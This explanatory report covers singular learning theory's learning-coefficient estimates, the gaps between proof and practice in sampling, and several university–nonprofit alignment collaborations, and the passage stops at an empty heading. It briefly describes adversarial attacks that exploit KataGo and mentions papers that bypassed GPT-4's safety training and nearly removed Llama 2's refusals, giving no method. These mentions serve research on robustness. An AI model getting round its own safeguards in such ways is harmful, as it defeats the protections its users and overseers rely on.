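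A transformer predicts each token in a passage from the tokens before it, so its predictions don't meet the theory's assumption of independent data. This seems to matter little for the estimates. When Hoogland and colleagues re-estimated the LLC of their regression network with a loss that satisfies the theory, the saved copies kept the same order and nearly the same values, except for the last copy. Urdshals and colleagues still call the assumption "a severe theoretical weakness" for language. Treating each full passage as one example avoids the problem for the first phase of training, but their framework doesn't yet explain what models gain from later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

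### Estimates away from a minimum

Hoogland and colleagues found that LLC estimates taken in the middle of training were stable if the sampler was restrained strongly enough. They called this surprising, since a network at that stage is rarely at a minimum, and one would expect the sampler to drift towards lower losses and return a negative LLC. They left the explanation as an open problem, but suggested that the sampler might be measuring a different landscape, in which the current parameters are at a critical point.

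Chen and Murfet (2025), in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, gave a partial answer. They broke down the patterns in text into modes, ranked by strength, so that a common pair of tokens counts for more than a rare one. They proved that if a network's gradients barely respond to the weak modes, the LLC estimate is almost the same as it would be without those modes in the data. A half-trained network may therefore be near a minimum for a simplified version of the text that has only the patterns it has learned.

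The theorem may not yet cover the kind of model it was meant to explain. Its proof requires that the gradient not change too fast from one parameter setting to the next. The limit is γ/(nβ), the strength of the restraint divided by the sampler's effective sample size. For Pythia-6.9B, Chen and Murfet used γ = 300 and nβ = 10, which gives a limit of 30. They found no published estimate of the gradient's rate of change for a large transformer. The closest was 150, five times the limit, for an image-recognition network with 270,000 parameters. Doubling γ and halving nβ would raise the limit to 120, still below 150.

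Chen and Murfet also argued that the inverse temperature β sets the resolution of the estimate, with higher values making it sensitive to rarer patterns. In practice, researchers set β far below the value in Watanabe's original result, 1/log n. With a million examples, that value makes nβ about 72,400, but Urdshals and colleagues used nβ = 30 because they could not get stable estimates at the theoretical setting. Watanabe's theorem allows any fixed multiple of 1/log n, but it only describes what happens as n grows and the multiple stays the same. According to *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026), the bias of the estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/log(nβ), so lowering nβ from 72,400 to 30 would make the bias about 3.3 times larger.

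Urdshals and colleagues list the role of the temperature among several "serious problems" with LLC estimation. Another is that their estimates were only in the hundreds for models with millions to billions of parameters, which they considered unrealistic. Under the estimator's formula, if nβ is 30, an estimate of 100 means that the sampled parameters have an average loss 3.3 higher than the trained model's. Guessing uniformly among Pythia's roughly 50,000 tokens gives a loss of only about 10.8, so the sampled models are much worse than the trained one. The theory, however, applies in the limit where the rise in loss approaches zero. For this reason, Urdshals and colleagues compared estimates only within one model, at the same settings, over the course of training.

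No theorem determines how strong the restraint should be either. Carroll and colleagues list γ = 0.01 for their regression networks, while Urdshals and colleagues used 300 for Pythia. In a perfectly flat direction, given enough time, a weight varies with a standard deviation of 10 under the weaker restraint and 0.06 under the stronger one. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) calls the restraint ad hoc and avoids it by measuring how far a network's predictions move from those of the trained network, instead of how far its loss rises. The trained network is always at a minimum of that measure, wherever training stopped. The method also needs far fewer samples.

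### Why the sampler has no guarantee

The ideal sampler follows a continuous path, with the gradient moving it towards lower loss and noise adding random motion. In the long run, it spends time in each region in proportion to that region's posterior probability. A computer has to approximate this path in separate steps, using the gradient at the start of each step for the whole step, although the gradient may change along the way.

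Suppose there is one weight w, nβ is 1 and the step size is 0.01. If the loss is w², each step (ignoring noise) moves the weight 1% of the way to zero, wherever it starts. If the loss is w⁴, each step changes the weight by −0.02w³. From w = 1 the sampler moves to 0.98, but from w = 11 it jumps to about −16, then to 61, then to −4,400. Once the weight is more than 10 from zero, each step lands further from zero than the last. A smaller step size raises this threshold but doesn't remove it, and noise will eventually carry the sampler past it.

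Standard proofs rule this out by assuming that the gradient never changes by more than some constant times the distance moved, which is called a global Lipschitz condition. Other proofs assume similar limits on the gradient's growth. Hitchcock and Hoogland trace the difficulty to 1996, when Gareth Roberts and Richard Tweedie showed that the basic method can fail when a distribution has degenerate critical points. In 2011 Martin Hutzenthaler and two colleagues proved that the method diverges whenever the gradient grows faster than linearly.

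Deep linear networks break the condition as soon as they have two layers. With one weight per layer, a network of N layers multiplies its input x by w₁w₂…w_N, so its squared error is (y − w₁w₂…w_N·x)². Expanding this gives a term with every weight squared, which has degree 2N. Hitchcock and Hoogland proved that the loss also has degree 2N with probability one when the layers are matrices. Its gradient has degree 2N − 1, which is linear for one layer but cubic for two. Networks in their benchmark have up to 40 layers, so the loss can reach degree 80. The Gaussian restraint can't compensate because its pull grows only linearly.

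The samplers often work anyway. An LLC run starts at or near a minimum and takes a limited number of small steps, so it may never reach the region where it would diverge. Hitchcock and Hoogland list the reason for this success as an open problem. They think proofs for a bounded parameter space might be possible, but these would not explain their results, since nothing in the experiments keeps the sampler inside a boundary. Explaining those results would require an account of which region a sampler actually explores.

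### A benchmark with exact answers

Researchers can check a sampler against known answers even without a proof. Furman and Lau did this only roughly for deep linear networks, because they knew the lowest LLC among all optimal settings but not the LLC at the setting they measured.

The difference shows up even in a network with two layers, each a two-by-two matrix, and a target function that is always zero. If all eight weights are zero, the LLC is 3/2. If the first matrix leaves its input unchanged and only the second is zero, the network computes the same function, but the LLC is 2. A sampler that correctly returned 2 for the second set of weights would look wrong if it were checked against 3/2.

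Hitchcock and Hoogland avoided this by constructing the optimal settings themselves. They began with simple matrices of zeros and ones, whose LLC they could calculate, and disguised them by inserting random invertible matrices that cancel between layers, which changes the weights but not the LLC. They tested the most degenerate optimal settings, which they call special parameters, in networks of about 100,000 to 100 million parameters. Generic parameters can be any optimal setting, but calculating their LLCs requires solving a series of integer optimization problems, which limited those networks to about 10,000 parameters.

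They ran five samplers at many step sizes and compared each estimate with the true value:

| Sampler | How it moves | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SGLD | Gradient plus noise | Accurate on average only at step sizes where many runs also fail |
| RMSPropSGLD | Smaller steps where gradients are large | Accurate over a wide range; fails obviously when the step is too large |
| AdamSGLD | Also uses a running average of gradients | Similar accuracy; gets worse gradually, with little warning |
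| SGHMC | Adds momentum | Better than SGLD but behind the two adaptive samplers |
| SGNHT | Adds momentum and adjusts its friction | Behind the two adaptive samplers |

The pattern was the same in every size class up to 100 million parameters. RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD also ranked pairs of networks more accurately, which matters more than exact values for most of the published work.

No sampler was accurate at all parameters. SGLD was accurate at generic parameters but gave estimates that were consistently too low at special ones, which fits the low estimates for very degenerate toy models in the first LLC paper. The two adaptive samplers gave estimates that varied less but were consistently too high at generic parameters. A sampler's error can therefore depend on degeneracy, which is what the sampler is meant to measure.

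The most worrying result came from a four-layer language model whose true LLC is unknown. When the step size was too large, RMSPropSGLD returned an error, but SGLD could return wrong values that looked plausible. Hoogland and colleagues had used SGLD to find their developmental stages. They checked their settings carefully and found similar stages in repeated training runs, but the measurement would be worth repeating with RMSPropSGLD.

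A sampler could pass the benchmark and still fail on forms of degeneracy that only nonlinear networks have. The LLC of a deep linear network is always half the number of independent constraints that define the nearby set of optimal settings, but in other models it can be lower. For example, the cross-shaped landscape w₁²w₂⁴ has an LLC of 1/4, while the constraint count would give 1/2. *Symmetries and Singularities* (2026) derives further exact LLCs and recommends testing the SGLD estimator against them.

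### Skalse's criticism and the replies

In November 2023, a month after Timaeus launched, Joar Skalse (2023) published *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*. Skalse had attended the Berkeley summit and had worked on why neural networks generalize, or do well on data they were not trained on. A large network can fit its training data in many ways, most of which would fail on new data, yet training usually finds one that works. Proponents of SLT had suggested that degeneracy was the reason. In their account, the posterior favours settings with a low LLC, these settings correspond to simple functions, and simple functions generalize.

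Skalse disputed that a low LLC implies a simple function. He described a 15-parameter learner that fits degree-four polynomials, built so that a complicated polynomial has a lower LLC than a constant. Given a single data point that both fit, this learner would be biased toward the complicated one. A learner's bias depends on its prior and on its parameter-function map, the rule that turns parameters into functions. Skalse argued that SLT abstracts away from both and so cannot explain generalization. In his view, neural networks generalize because their map assigns far more parameter settings to simple functions than to complicated ones.

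He also objected that SLT describes the limit of infinite data, where classical theory already guarantees good generalization, and that it assumes a very smooth loss, which networks built from ReLUs don't have. He did not mind that SLT treats networks as Bayesian learners, because he thought gradient descent behaved much like Bayesian sampling.

Murfet's reply split the puzzle in two. SLT comes close to explaining how a model with more parameters than it needs can generalize at all, he wrote, if one accepts the infinite-data limit and the step from Bayesian learning to gradient descent. It is far from explaining why neural networks in particular do so on natural data. Skalse answered that this was exactly his criticism. Murfet still thought that SLT had narrowed the problem, because in the Bayesian setting the expected error on new data is about

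L₀ + (λ + ν)/n

where L₀ is roughly the loss at the best setting, λ is the learning coefficient and ν is a second quantity from the theory, called the singular fluctuation. The remaining task is to explain why all three are low for neural networks. Skalse agreed that this was a real reduction but expected faster progress from studying the parameter-function map.

Others defended the theory more strongly. Patrick Forré, in *A comment by Patrick Foré, professor from University of Amsterdam* (the title misspells his name), pointed out that the learning coefficient is calculated from the data, the prior and the parameter-function map, so SLT does take the map into account. Skalse's own example works only because SLT does this. Carroll called the polynomials pathological and expected low LLCs to go with simple functions in real networks, and Skalse agreed. Another commenter gave a reason to expect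 this. The graph of a small ReLU network is made of straight segments, and when two neighbouring segments line up, the joint between them can slide without changing the graph. Simpler graphs have more of this freedom. Skalse replied that this too depends on how the functions are parameterized.

Both sides were right about the map. SLT takes it as an input, as Forré said, but has no general result about what neural networks' maps are like. Furman and Lau later made Skalse's main point using a lookup-table example with exact numbers. The criticism does not apply to the LLC as a measure of degeneracy.

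Murfet also conceded that some of the writing about SLT had misled people, including some at the Berkeley summit who believed SLT had solved the puzzle. He now saw its value in understanding phase transitions and emerging structure, a use Skalse also thought promising. He wrote of the infinite-data limit that "the validity of asymptotics is an empirical question."

### Criticism since 2025

In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, written after the first susceptibility results, Dmitry Vaintrob argues that the experiments do not answer that question in SLT's favour. He accepts the theorems and admires the measurements, but he thinks real networks have too little data relative to their parameters for the limit to describe them. He also points out that a singularity has to be exact. The loss w⁴ has an LLC of 1/4, but adding 0.0001w² raises it to 1/2. The change is detectable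 only in rises in loss of around 0.00000001 or less, and at any coarser scale the landscape still behaves as though the LLC were 1/4.

One of Vaintrob's examples is approximating a large matrix by a product of two smaller ones. The singular values of a trained network's weight matrices, which measure how strongly each matrix stretches its input in different directions, tend to shrink gradually instead of dropping to zero. An SLT prediction would need to treat the small ones as zero, which gives the wrong growth rate for the free energy. Vaintrob would therefore call the LLC estimate a heat capacity, a term from physics, and drop the claim that a singularity explains it.

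Chen and Murfet partly answer this objection by proving that the estimator measures a coarsened landscape. The measurement is therefore still meaningful, but it is not strictly the LLC of the network's actual loss, and it depends on the temperature.

Outright failed replications are hard to find. Outside users mostly report instability. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) had to tune the sampler to keep it numerically stable and used different settings for different experiments. Ji and colleagues' finding that the sampler strays far from Pythia-1B is more serious, because it concerns what the estimates mean. The scarcity of failed replications is only weak reassurance, since few groups outside the partnership have attempted replications and there is no known true LLC for a language model to check estimates against.

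### Did the split cause the gaps?

The papers show that the people running the experiments knew about these gaps, which suggests that divided labour did not cause them. Hoogland and colleagues, who included Timaeus staff and university mathematicians, set out the assumptions of LLC estimation in the main text and the trouble with minima in an appendix. Urdshals of Timaeus was joint first author of the paper that lists the serious problems and is an author of the later proof that a local estimator converges, given perfect samples.

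The dates also count against the split. The Melbourne mathematicians introduced the Gaussian restraint and the estimator's other shortcuts before Timaeus launched, and the obstacle to a convergence proof predates those shortcuts.

Hitchcock, a Melbourne doctoral student, and Hoogland, a Timaeus founder, developed the benchmark together, and CSIRO, not Timaeus, supplied the compute. Simon Pepin Lehalleur, one of the two mathematicians whose results give the LLC at generic parameters, commented on an earlier version. Theory directly improved the experiment here, because his feedback led Hitchcock and Hoogland to treat special and generic parameters separately.

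The division of labour did not create the gaps between proof and practice, but it may have widened them. By October 2025 the partners had published estimates for a model with 6.9 billion parameters, about 70 times as many as the largest network in the benchmark, and nobody had explained why the sampler worked on either. A mathematics department without engineers would probably have stayed with small models for longer, which would have kept practice closer to what had been proved.

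Theory lags behind practice in the rest of deep learning too, including inside companies that employ both theorists and engineers. Hitchcock and Hoogland note that many convergence proofs for ordinary training methods rely on similar assumptions, which degenerate landscapes may violate. Companies still train large models with those methods, and they can check whether training worked by measuring a model's loss on new text. An LLC estimate for a language model can't be checked so directly. Compressibility provides only an indirect test, so a missing proof matters more for LLC estimation than for training.

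## The same split in other alignment collaborations

Other universities and nonprofits have collaborated on problems whose answers are easier to check than an LLC estimate, or on problems with hardly any theory. Five of these collaborations have at least a partial public record of what each side contributed.

### LEACE, a theorem with a formula

A language model turns text into lists of numbers, called representations, and passes them from layer to layer. Researchers sometimes want to remove one concept from a representation, such as the gender of the person a text describes, to stop the model from using that concept or to find out how much the model depends on it. The concept is usually spread across many of the numbers, so deleting one or two rarely removes it.

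*LEACE* (Belrose et al., June 2023), short for least-squares concept erasure, gave an exact formula for the removal. The team came from Bar-Ilan University in Israel, ETH Zürich, the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton and EleutherAI, a nonprofit that builds open language models. The academics had worked on the problem first. In 2022, Shauli Ravfogel of Bar-Ilan and Ryan Cotterell of ETH Zürich published an earlier erasure method, RLACE, with two colleagues. Ravfogel and Cotterell also helped write a formal definition of successful erasure, called guardedness.

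The LEACE paper uses a version of that definition for linear classifiers, which multiply each number in a representation by a weight and add up the results. A representation linearly guards a concept if no linear classifier can use it to predict the concept better than a constant guess. The main theorem is that this holds exactly when every class has the same average representation. For gender, the average representation of texts about women must equal the average for texts about men.

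If two groups have the same average representation, a linear classifier can do no better than give everyone the same score. Its average score for a group depends only on the group's average representation, and the theorem covers convex measures of error, for which a spread of scores never does better than their average. Equal averages are also necessary, because if they differ, a classifier can improve on the best constant guess by adjusting its scores slightly in the direction of the difference. In the LessWrong discussion *LEAst-squares Concept Erasure (LEACE)*, one of the paper's authors named this second half of the theorem as what the paper added to earlier work.

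Many edits make the averages equal, including one that replaces every representation with zeros. LEACE is the edit that changes the representations least, measured by average squared distance:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − E[X])

Here x is one representation and E[X] is the average over all of them. W rescales the data so that it varies equally in every direction, P picks out the directions correlated with the concept, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. The formula then subtracts the result from x.

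Suppose a representation has only two numbers and the data has as many women as men. The first number is 1 or −1 for reasons unrelated to gender. The second equals the first plus 1 for women, and the first minus 1 for men. Setting the second number to zero makes the averages for women and men equal, with an average squared change of 2. LEACE instead replaces the second number with a copy of the first. This removes only the gender term, and the average squared change is 1.

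Belrose and colleagues first tested the formula on short biographies, using representations from BERT, an older language model. After the edit, a standard linear classifier could predict gender no better than chance, while the accuracy of a classifier trained to predict profession fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical gap between how often the profession classifier was right about men and about women fell from 0.198 to 0.084, but it rose again to 0.158 when the researchers retrained that classifier on the edited representations. The theorem guarantees that a linear classifier cannot recover gender, but it does not guarantee that a classifier trained for another task will treat men and women equally.

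They also removed information about parts of speech, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. An earlier method deleted 360 dimensions from one layer of BERT and still left some of the information behind. LEACE deleted only 17, because the data had 18 parts of speech and their 18 averages can differ in at most 17 independent directions.

Since LEACE deletes so little, the researchers could apply it to every layer of much larger models. They worked from the first layer to the last, because an edit to one layer changes what the next one receives. They measured how badly each model then predicted text, in bits per byte, where lower is better:

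| | LLaMA, 30 billion parameters | Pythia, 6.9 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Random directions erased | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Parts of speech erased with LEACE | 1.96 | 3.57 |
| Parts of speech erased with SAL, an earlier method | 3.16 | 4.17 |
| Guessing from token frequencies alone | 2.90 | 2.66 |

Belrose and colleagues took this as strong evidence that the models depend on parts of speech. The comparison with random directions supports this conclusion, but the Pythia result is hard to interpret because the edited model did worse than a guess that ignores context. The edits had probably damaged more than the model's grammar. They themselves called for experiments with narrower concepts.

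The first LEACE paper reached models with 30 billion parameters, while the Melbourne and Timaeus group needed 20 months to get from its first language-model estimates to 6.9 billion. LEACE needs only averages and covariances, which a program can update as data arrives, and it has no sampler to tune. The experiments still took some engineering, including storing up to 500 gigabytes of intermediate results, and the cloud company CoreWeave provided the computing time. But the form of the theorem probably affected the pace more than the choice of partners did.

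The acknowledgements list CoreWeave and the fellowship that supported Ravfogel, but they don't identify who proved the theorems or wrote the software. The earlier papers suggest that the academics brought the definition and experience with older methods. EleutherAI hosts the code and had built the Pythia models. It also did theory, later publishing a proof of the best edit when the program is given each example's class.

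LEACE was still in use in late 2026. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) treats it as a special case of a broader framework, along with SPLINCE, a later method that also protects information needed for a chosen task. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) uses LEACE as its main method for erasing a concept across a whole dataset, but points out that rankings can still be informative when averages are equal. For example, if three women score 0, 0 and 3 and three men each score 1, both averages are 1, but a randomly chosen man outscores a randomly chosen woman two times out of three.

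### Attacks on Go programs

A project on the board game Go used far more compute and almost no new theory. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for weaknesses in KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. The team came mainly from FAR.AI, MIT and the University of California, Berkeley. They released the paper that November and presented it at a leading conference in 2023.

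They trained a second program, the adversary, by playing it against a fixed copy of KataGo. When the adversary planned ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict its opponent's replies. It started against early, weak versions and moved on to stronger ones as its win rate rose.

Training the first adversary took the equivalent of 20 days on one V100, an older GPU. The adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search (without looking ahead). It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary had more points. The team then added a rule to KataGo that prevented this, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the new version.

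A second adversary, trained against the protected version for 2,223 GPU-days, found a different weakness. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captured it. The adversary won all 1,048 games against the protected version when KataGo played without search. With 4,096 steps of search per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, but the adversary still won 95.7% of 1,052 games. It also won 36 of 50 games against the ordinary version of KataGo searching ten million steps per move. Amateur players can easily beat the adversary, so its wins came from exploiting a specific flaw rather than from being better at Go.

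The main training runs, including a later one against an improved KataGo, took about 3,400 GPU-days in total. A group with four V100s would have needed more than two years to complete them.

This paper's contribution statement, the most detailed of the five, doesn't show university theorists handing ideas to nonprofit engineers. Tony Wang of MIT invented and programmed the main search method and ran many of the experiments. Adam Gleave, who listed both Berkeley and FAR.AI as affiliations, managed the project, wrote the core of the paper and helped run the computing cluster. Tom Tseng of FAR.AI tested the attack on other Go programs and ran many of the evaluations. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert at FAR.AI and McGill University, analyzed the strategy and learned to use it himself, winning more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help during play. Nora Belrose,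 who was then at FAR.AI and seven months later was lead author on LEACE, programmed the rule about passing and simpler attacks for comparison. Michael Dennis of Berkeley found the board position that inspired the project, and two Berkeley professors, Sergey Levine and Stuart Russell, gave guidance.

The project did have some bearing on theory. Go programs learn by playing against themselves, and an idealized version of this process has been proven to end in a strategy no opponent can exploit. KataGo's training differs from the idealized version, so the attack doesn't contradict the proof, but it does show that the proof gives little assurance that programs people actually use can't be exploited.

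The experiments had a quicker effect on practice. KataGo's developers began including ring positions in 0.08% of its training games, and the adversary's win rate fell close to zero. After another 1,155 GPU-days of training, the adversary won 47% of 400 games against the improved KataGo at 4,096 steps per move. Tony Wang and colleagues thought that much more training against such attacks might eventually make attacking KataGo take too much computation. The collaboration was for a single paper, though FAR.AI has continued.

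### A cluster for academics

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, lends professors a computing cluster and leaves most of the research to them. Its *CAIS Compute Cluster Resources and Documentation* describes 32 machines with eight A100 GPUs each. The total of 256 GPUs is 64 times the four used for the median paper on large models. Each machine has 640 gigabytes of GPU memory, enough to hold the parameters and gradients of a model with 100 billion parameters.

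The Center's staff help users run their programs. The Center for AI Safety's *Compute Cluster* lists 16 professors among the users, at universities including Berkeley, Stanford, ETH Zürich and Tübingen. The cluster is free, but according to the Center's *New Project Approval Form*, staff must approve each new project, and they exclude work that makes AI more capable in general, even if it would also make AI safer. The Center therefore has some influence over which questions professors study, although it usually takes no part in the research.

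The papers cover many subjects. One team found an automatic way around the safety training of GPT-4 and other models, and another showed that models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn that B is A. A third cut the refusal rate of Meta's Llama 2 on harmful requests to below 1% with a budget of a few hundred dollars, so it probably didn't need a large cluster. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center, is an author on several of the papers, so the Center sometimes supplies researchers as well as machines.

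The cluster's effect would be hard to measure. The Center asks users to acknowledge it in their papers, so outsiders can count those papers but can't tell which ones needed the cluster. Lending a computer also doesn't connect theory with experiment, since a professor still has to find both theorists and programmers before using the cluster to join their work.

By September 2025 the Center had narrowed access, accepting new outside users only if they held AI safety grants from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organization. Its application form, Center for AI Safety's *Applications for CAIS Compute Cluster*, was closed. The Alignment Project, led by the UK AI Security Institute, offers academics larger packages, enough to hire engineers as well. Each project can receive up to $1.3 million along with compute, according to Schmidt Sciences, one of the program's backers.

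### LawZero and Mila

Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the Université de Montréal and one of the most cited researchers in AI, announced his own nonprofit, LawZero, on 3 June 2025 (LawZero, 2025). It is developing what he calls Scientist AI, a system that would make predictions without pursuing goals and could act as a check on AI agents, which do pursue them. LawZero grew out of Mila, a research institute that Bengio also founded.

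LawZero's initial backing was about 200 times Timaeus's first grant. The Star's *AI pioneer launches research group to help build safer agents* (2025) reported $30 million in backing and a team of more than 15 researchers. According to LawZero, a later grant brought the total to over $35 million. Wikipedia's *LawZero* gives a staff of about 30 in 2026, with Mila still the operating partner.

Bengio kept his university post when he launched LawZero. The Decoder's *Yoshua Bengio launches LawZero to develop safe AI systems* reported at the time that he planned to step down as Mila's scientific director. But LawZero's *Yoshua Bengio* still lists him as a full professor and Mila's scientific adviser, as well as co-president and scientific director of LawZero. He has help with the management that usually falls to a founder. *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin,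 2026) names Sam Ramadori as chief executive and Catherine Saine as vice-president of operations. LawZero has also hired Philippe Beaudoin as senior director of research.

These sources document jobs and money, but not who at LawZero, Mila or the university did which piece of research, and they report no measured result to compare with the other cases. LawZero is therefore useful evidence of how a professor can found a nonprofit and keep a university post, but not yet of whether the arrangement brings theory and experiment closer together.

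### The Alignment Research Center

Paul Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in Berkeley in 2021. Unlike most nonprofits that work with academics, ARC does its own theory. It aims to predict how a neural network will behave by analyzing its parameters instead of running it on many examples. If a network would do something catastrophic once in a trillion uses, testers would probably never see it, but analyzing the parameters might reveal the danger.

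Some ideas at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) came from universities. The mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed that any outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this into a conjecture about reversible circuits, simple computing devices whose output always determines their input. Each circuit takes in 3n bits and outputs 3n bits, and the coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros.

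With n = 5, there are 1,024 inputs that end in five zeros. If the circuit behaved randomly, each would have a 1 in 32 chance of producing an output that also ends in five zeros. The chance that none of them does is about one in 130 trillion, so a circuit with this property very likely has some special structure. ARC conjectures that a fast program could check a short explanation of that structure for every such circuit, while for 99% of random circuits no explanation would pass. If the figure were 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, an open problem about whether certain statements always have short proofs.

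ARC addressed the conjecture to complexity theorists, who study how much computation a problem requires, and asked them to say if it was false. The UK AI Security Institute has made a broader appeal to the same group in *Computational Complexity Theory*, asking for formal guarantees about methods in which people or weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones.

In 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) moved to a more concrete goal, which its *Competing with sampling* describes as outperforming random sampling. For example, if the input to a single ReLU unit follows a standard bell curve, calculus gives an average output of about 0.399. Estimating that average from 10,000 random inputs would typically give an error of about 0.006.

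Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, extended this to whole networks with random weights. Their method starts from the known input distribution and calculates how it changes layer by layer. It tracks averages, covariances and, when more accuracy is needed, higher-order cumulants, which measure departures from a bell curve. They proved that for small enough errors, the method matches the accuracy of sampling while reducing computation by a factor of the network's width, apart from constants. In experiments on networks 256 units wide with four hidden layers, it beat sampling by a factor of more than 100 in some cases.

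The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the main experiments used ReLUs, which are not polynomials. Wu and colleagues think they could extend the proof, and they can check any estimate by running enough samples. However, the theorem applies to networks with random weights, and trained networks are a harder case.

All six authors gave ARC as their affiliation, so this result is not an example of university theorists working with nonprofit engineers. The paper lists four joint first authors and two joint senior authors, and the same group produced the proofs, the software and the experiments. One of the six, Michael Winer, also belonged to a university-style institution. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), by a physicist who spent two weeks there, describes him as a postdoctoral researcher at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton with an official ARC affiliation.

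Other academics have joined for shorter periods. ARC gave the visiting physicist small projects suited to statistical physics, and it usually tries out new researchers with a ten-week stay. Eric Neyman interned at ARC in 2022, and a chapter of his doctoral thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), continues ARC's work. In a later post on estimating averages of random products, ARC names six people and describes them collectively as researchers, visitors and collaborators, without saying who did what.

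In the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, from June 2026, Winer writes that ARC can share some of its work with academics. One could extend the method to transformers and another to a problem from condensed matter physics, because each already understands the mathematics of a particular kind of system. He doesn't think ARC can yet share its work on estimation on real data, because outsiders would first have to learn too much background. ARC says it has also opened its problem on random networks to anyone, through a contest with the competition site AIcrowd.

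### Which arrangements bring theory and experiment together

LEACE was a joint project on one paper, not a long research programme. ARC fits none of the usual forms of support, because the nonprofit leads the theory and academics take on parts of it.

| Arrangement | Case | University side | Nonprofit side | Record of who did what | Integration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute only | Center for AI Safety cluster | Questions, researchers, software | 256 GPUs, technical support | Clear for the cluster, varies by paper | Depends on each user |
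| Shared engineering project | Go attacks, 2022–2023 | Main search method, guidance | Management, engineering, Go expertise | Full contribution statement | Little theory to test |
| Joint theory and experiment | LEACE, 2023 | Definition of guardedness, earlier methods | Code, language models, some theory | Mostly inferred from earlier papers | Close |
| Nonprofit founded by a professor | LawZero, since 2025 | Scientific director, early support from Mila | Staff, funding, management | Jobs and money only | Not yet known |
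| Theory led by the nonprofit | ARC, since 2021 | Ideas, visitors, smaller problems | Main theory, software, experiments | Clear for the 2026 paper, thin for visitors | Close within ARC |

In both closely integrated cases, the theory makes a prediction that a program can check independently. If LEACE works, a linear classifier does no better than chance, and if ARC's estimate is right, enough random samples will match it. The number of institutions seems to matter less, since LEACE had authors from four organizations and ARC's estimator from one.

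It also seems to help when the same people understand the theory and run the experiments, as they do at ARC. The evidence from LEACE is weaker, because nobody recorded which authors did both. Compute and money have no clear connection with how well theory and experiments are integrated. The Go project used thousands of GPU-days without testing much theory, and LawZero's large budget is little evidence of how its researchers work together.

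Five cases with uneven records can't show that any of these features causes close integration, but they suggest that Melbourne and Timaeus had a harder time mainly because nobody could check their LLC estimates for language models.

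## What studies of scientific teams find about divided labour

Researchers who study science can use grant records, citations and contribution statements to compare far more than five collaborations. Their samples cover ordinary science, and the main studies don't single out partnerships between universities and nonprofits.

### The cost of coordinating

In 2005 Jonathon Cummings and Sara Kiesler reported on 62 projects funded by the US National Science Foundation. Projects spread over more universities had worse coordination and fewer good outcomes, while projects that mixed more disciplines did about as well as the rest.

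Cummings and Kiesler (2007), in *Coordination costs and project outcomes in multi-university collaborations*, then studied 491 collaborations funded by the same agency. They counted outcomes such as new knowledge, new tools and trained students. Projects did better when investigators divided responsibility for tasks and shared knowledge. Projects with more universities coordinated less in these ways and had fewer outcomes, and the lack of coordination statistically accounted for the shortfall.

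If so, a partnership can avoid much of the disadvantage by working to stay in contact, as Melbourne and Timaeus did with their seminars, chat server and retreats. But the cause could also run the other way, since investigators whose project is going well have more to tell each other.

In INSciTS's slides *Collaborative Dynamics of Distributed Science Teams* (2010), Cummings lists the effects of distance between colleagues: less informal conversation, less common ground, less awareness of what the others are doing, and more delays and misunderstandings. Suppose an engineer's sampler returns a negative LLC. If the theorist works down the hall, the engineer may well show her the result. If she is in another country, he may just change the settings until the estimate looks sensible, without telling her.

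Cummings also looked at differences between institutions, such as which journals count, who gets credit as an author, what earns a promotion and when people teach. A department and a nonprofit probably differ more on these points than two departments do. For example, a doctoral student needs a thesis, while an engineer on a six-month grant needs working software.

### Who conceives the research

Lin, Frey and Wu (2022) argue in *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas* that distance may do the most harm early in a project. At that stage, much of what people know is tacit: they can't yet put it into words, and they share it more easily in person. Once the idea has become a formula or a program, colleagues can work on it from anywhere.

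To test this, they collected contribution statements from 89,575 papers in four journals, *Nature*, *Science*, *PNAS* and *PLOS ONE*, published between 2003 and 2020. They called a team onsite if all its authors' institutions were in one city and remote if not. For 21,373 scientists who had worked in both kinds of team, they calculated how often each person took part in four activities:

| Activity | Onsite teams | Remote teams |
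|---|---|---|
| Conceiving the research | 63% | 51% |
| Writing the paper | 60% | 49% |
| Analyzing data | 58% | 50% |
| Performing experiments | 42% | 43% |

Adjusting for field, period, team size and the individual scientist reduced the drop in conceiving research from 12 percentage points to about 5. Lin, Frey and Wu also followed 15,294 pairs of scientists who had worked together both onsite and remotely. The chance that both helped conceive the research was 33.5% onsite and 28.3% remotely, a gap that shrank to about 2 percentage points after adjustment. This is the closest comparison to a long partnership because it looks at the same two people in both settings.

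The drop from onsite to remote teams was larger when one author was much more established than the other. In onsite teams, two authors conceived the research together about 34% of the time, regardless of the gap in their citations. In remote teams, the figure was 33% for equally cited authors but 23% when one had 10,000 times as many citations as the other. A remote partnership between a senior theorist and young engineers would pair authors with unequal citation counts.

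These results fit the sceptic's picture, in which theorists think and distant engineers carry out instructions, but distance may not be the cause. A professor who already has an idea may recruit a specialist in another city, too late for the specialist to help conceive it. Tracking the same people across projects doesn't rule this out, because someone can start one project and join another for a particular skill.

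### Specialists and generalists

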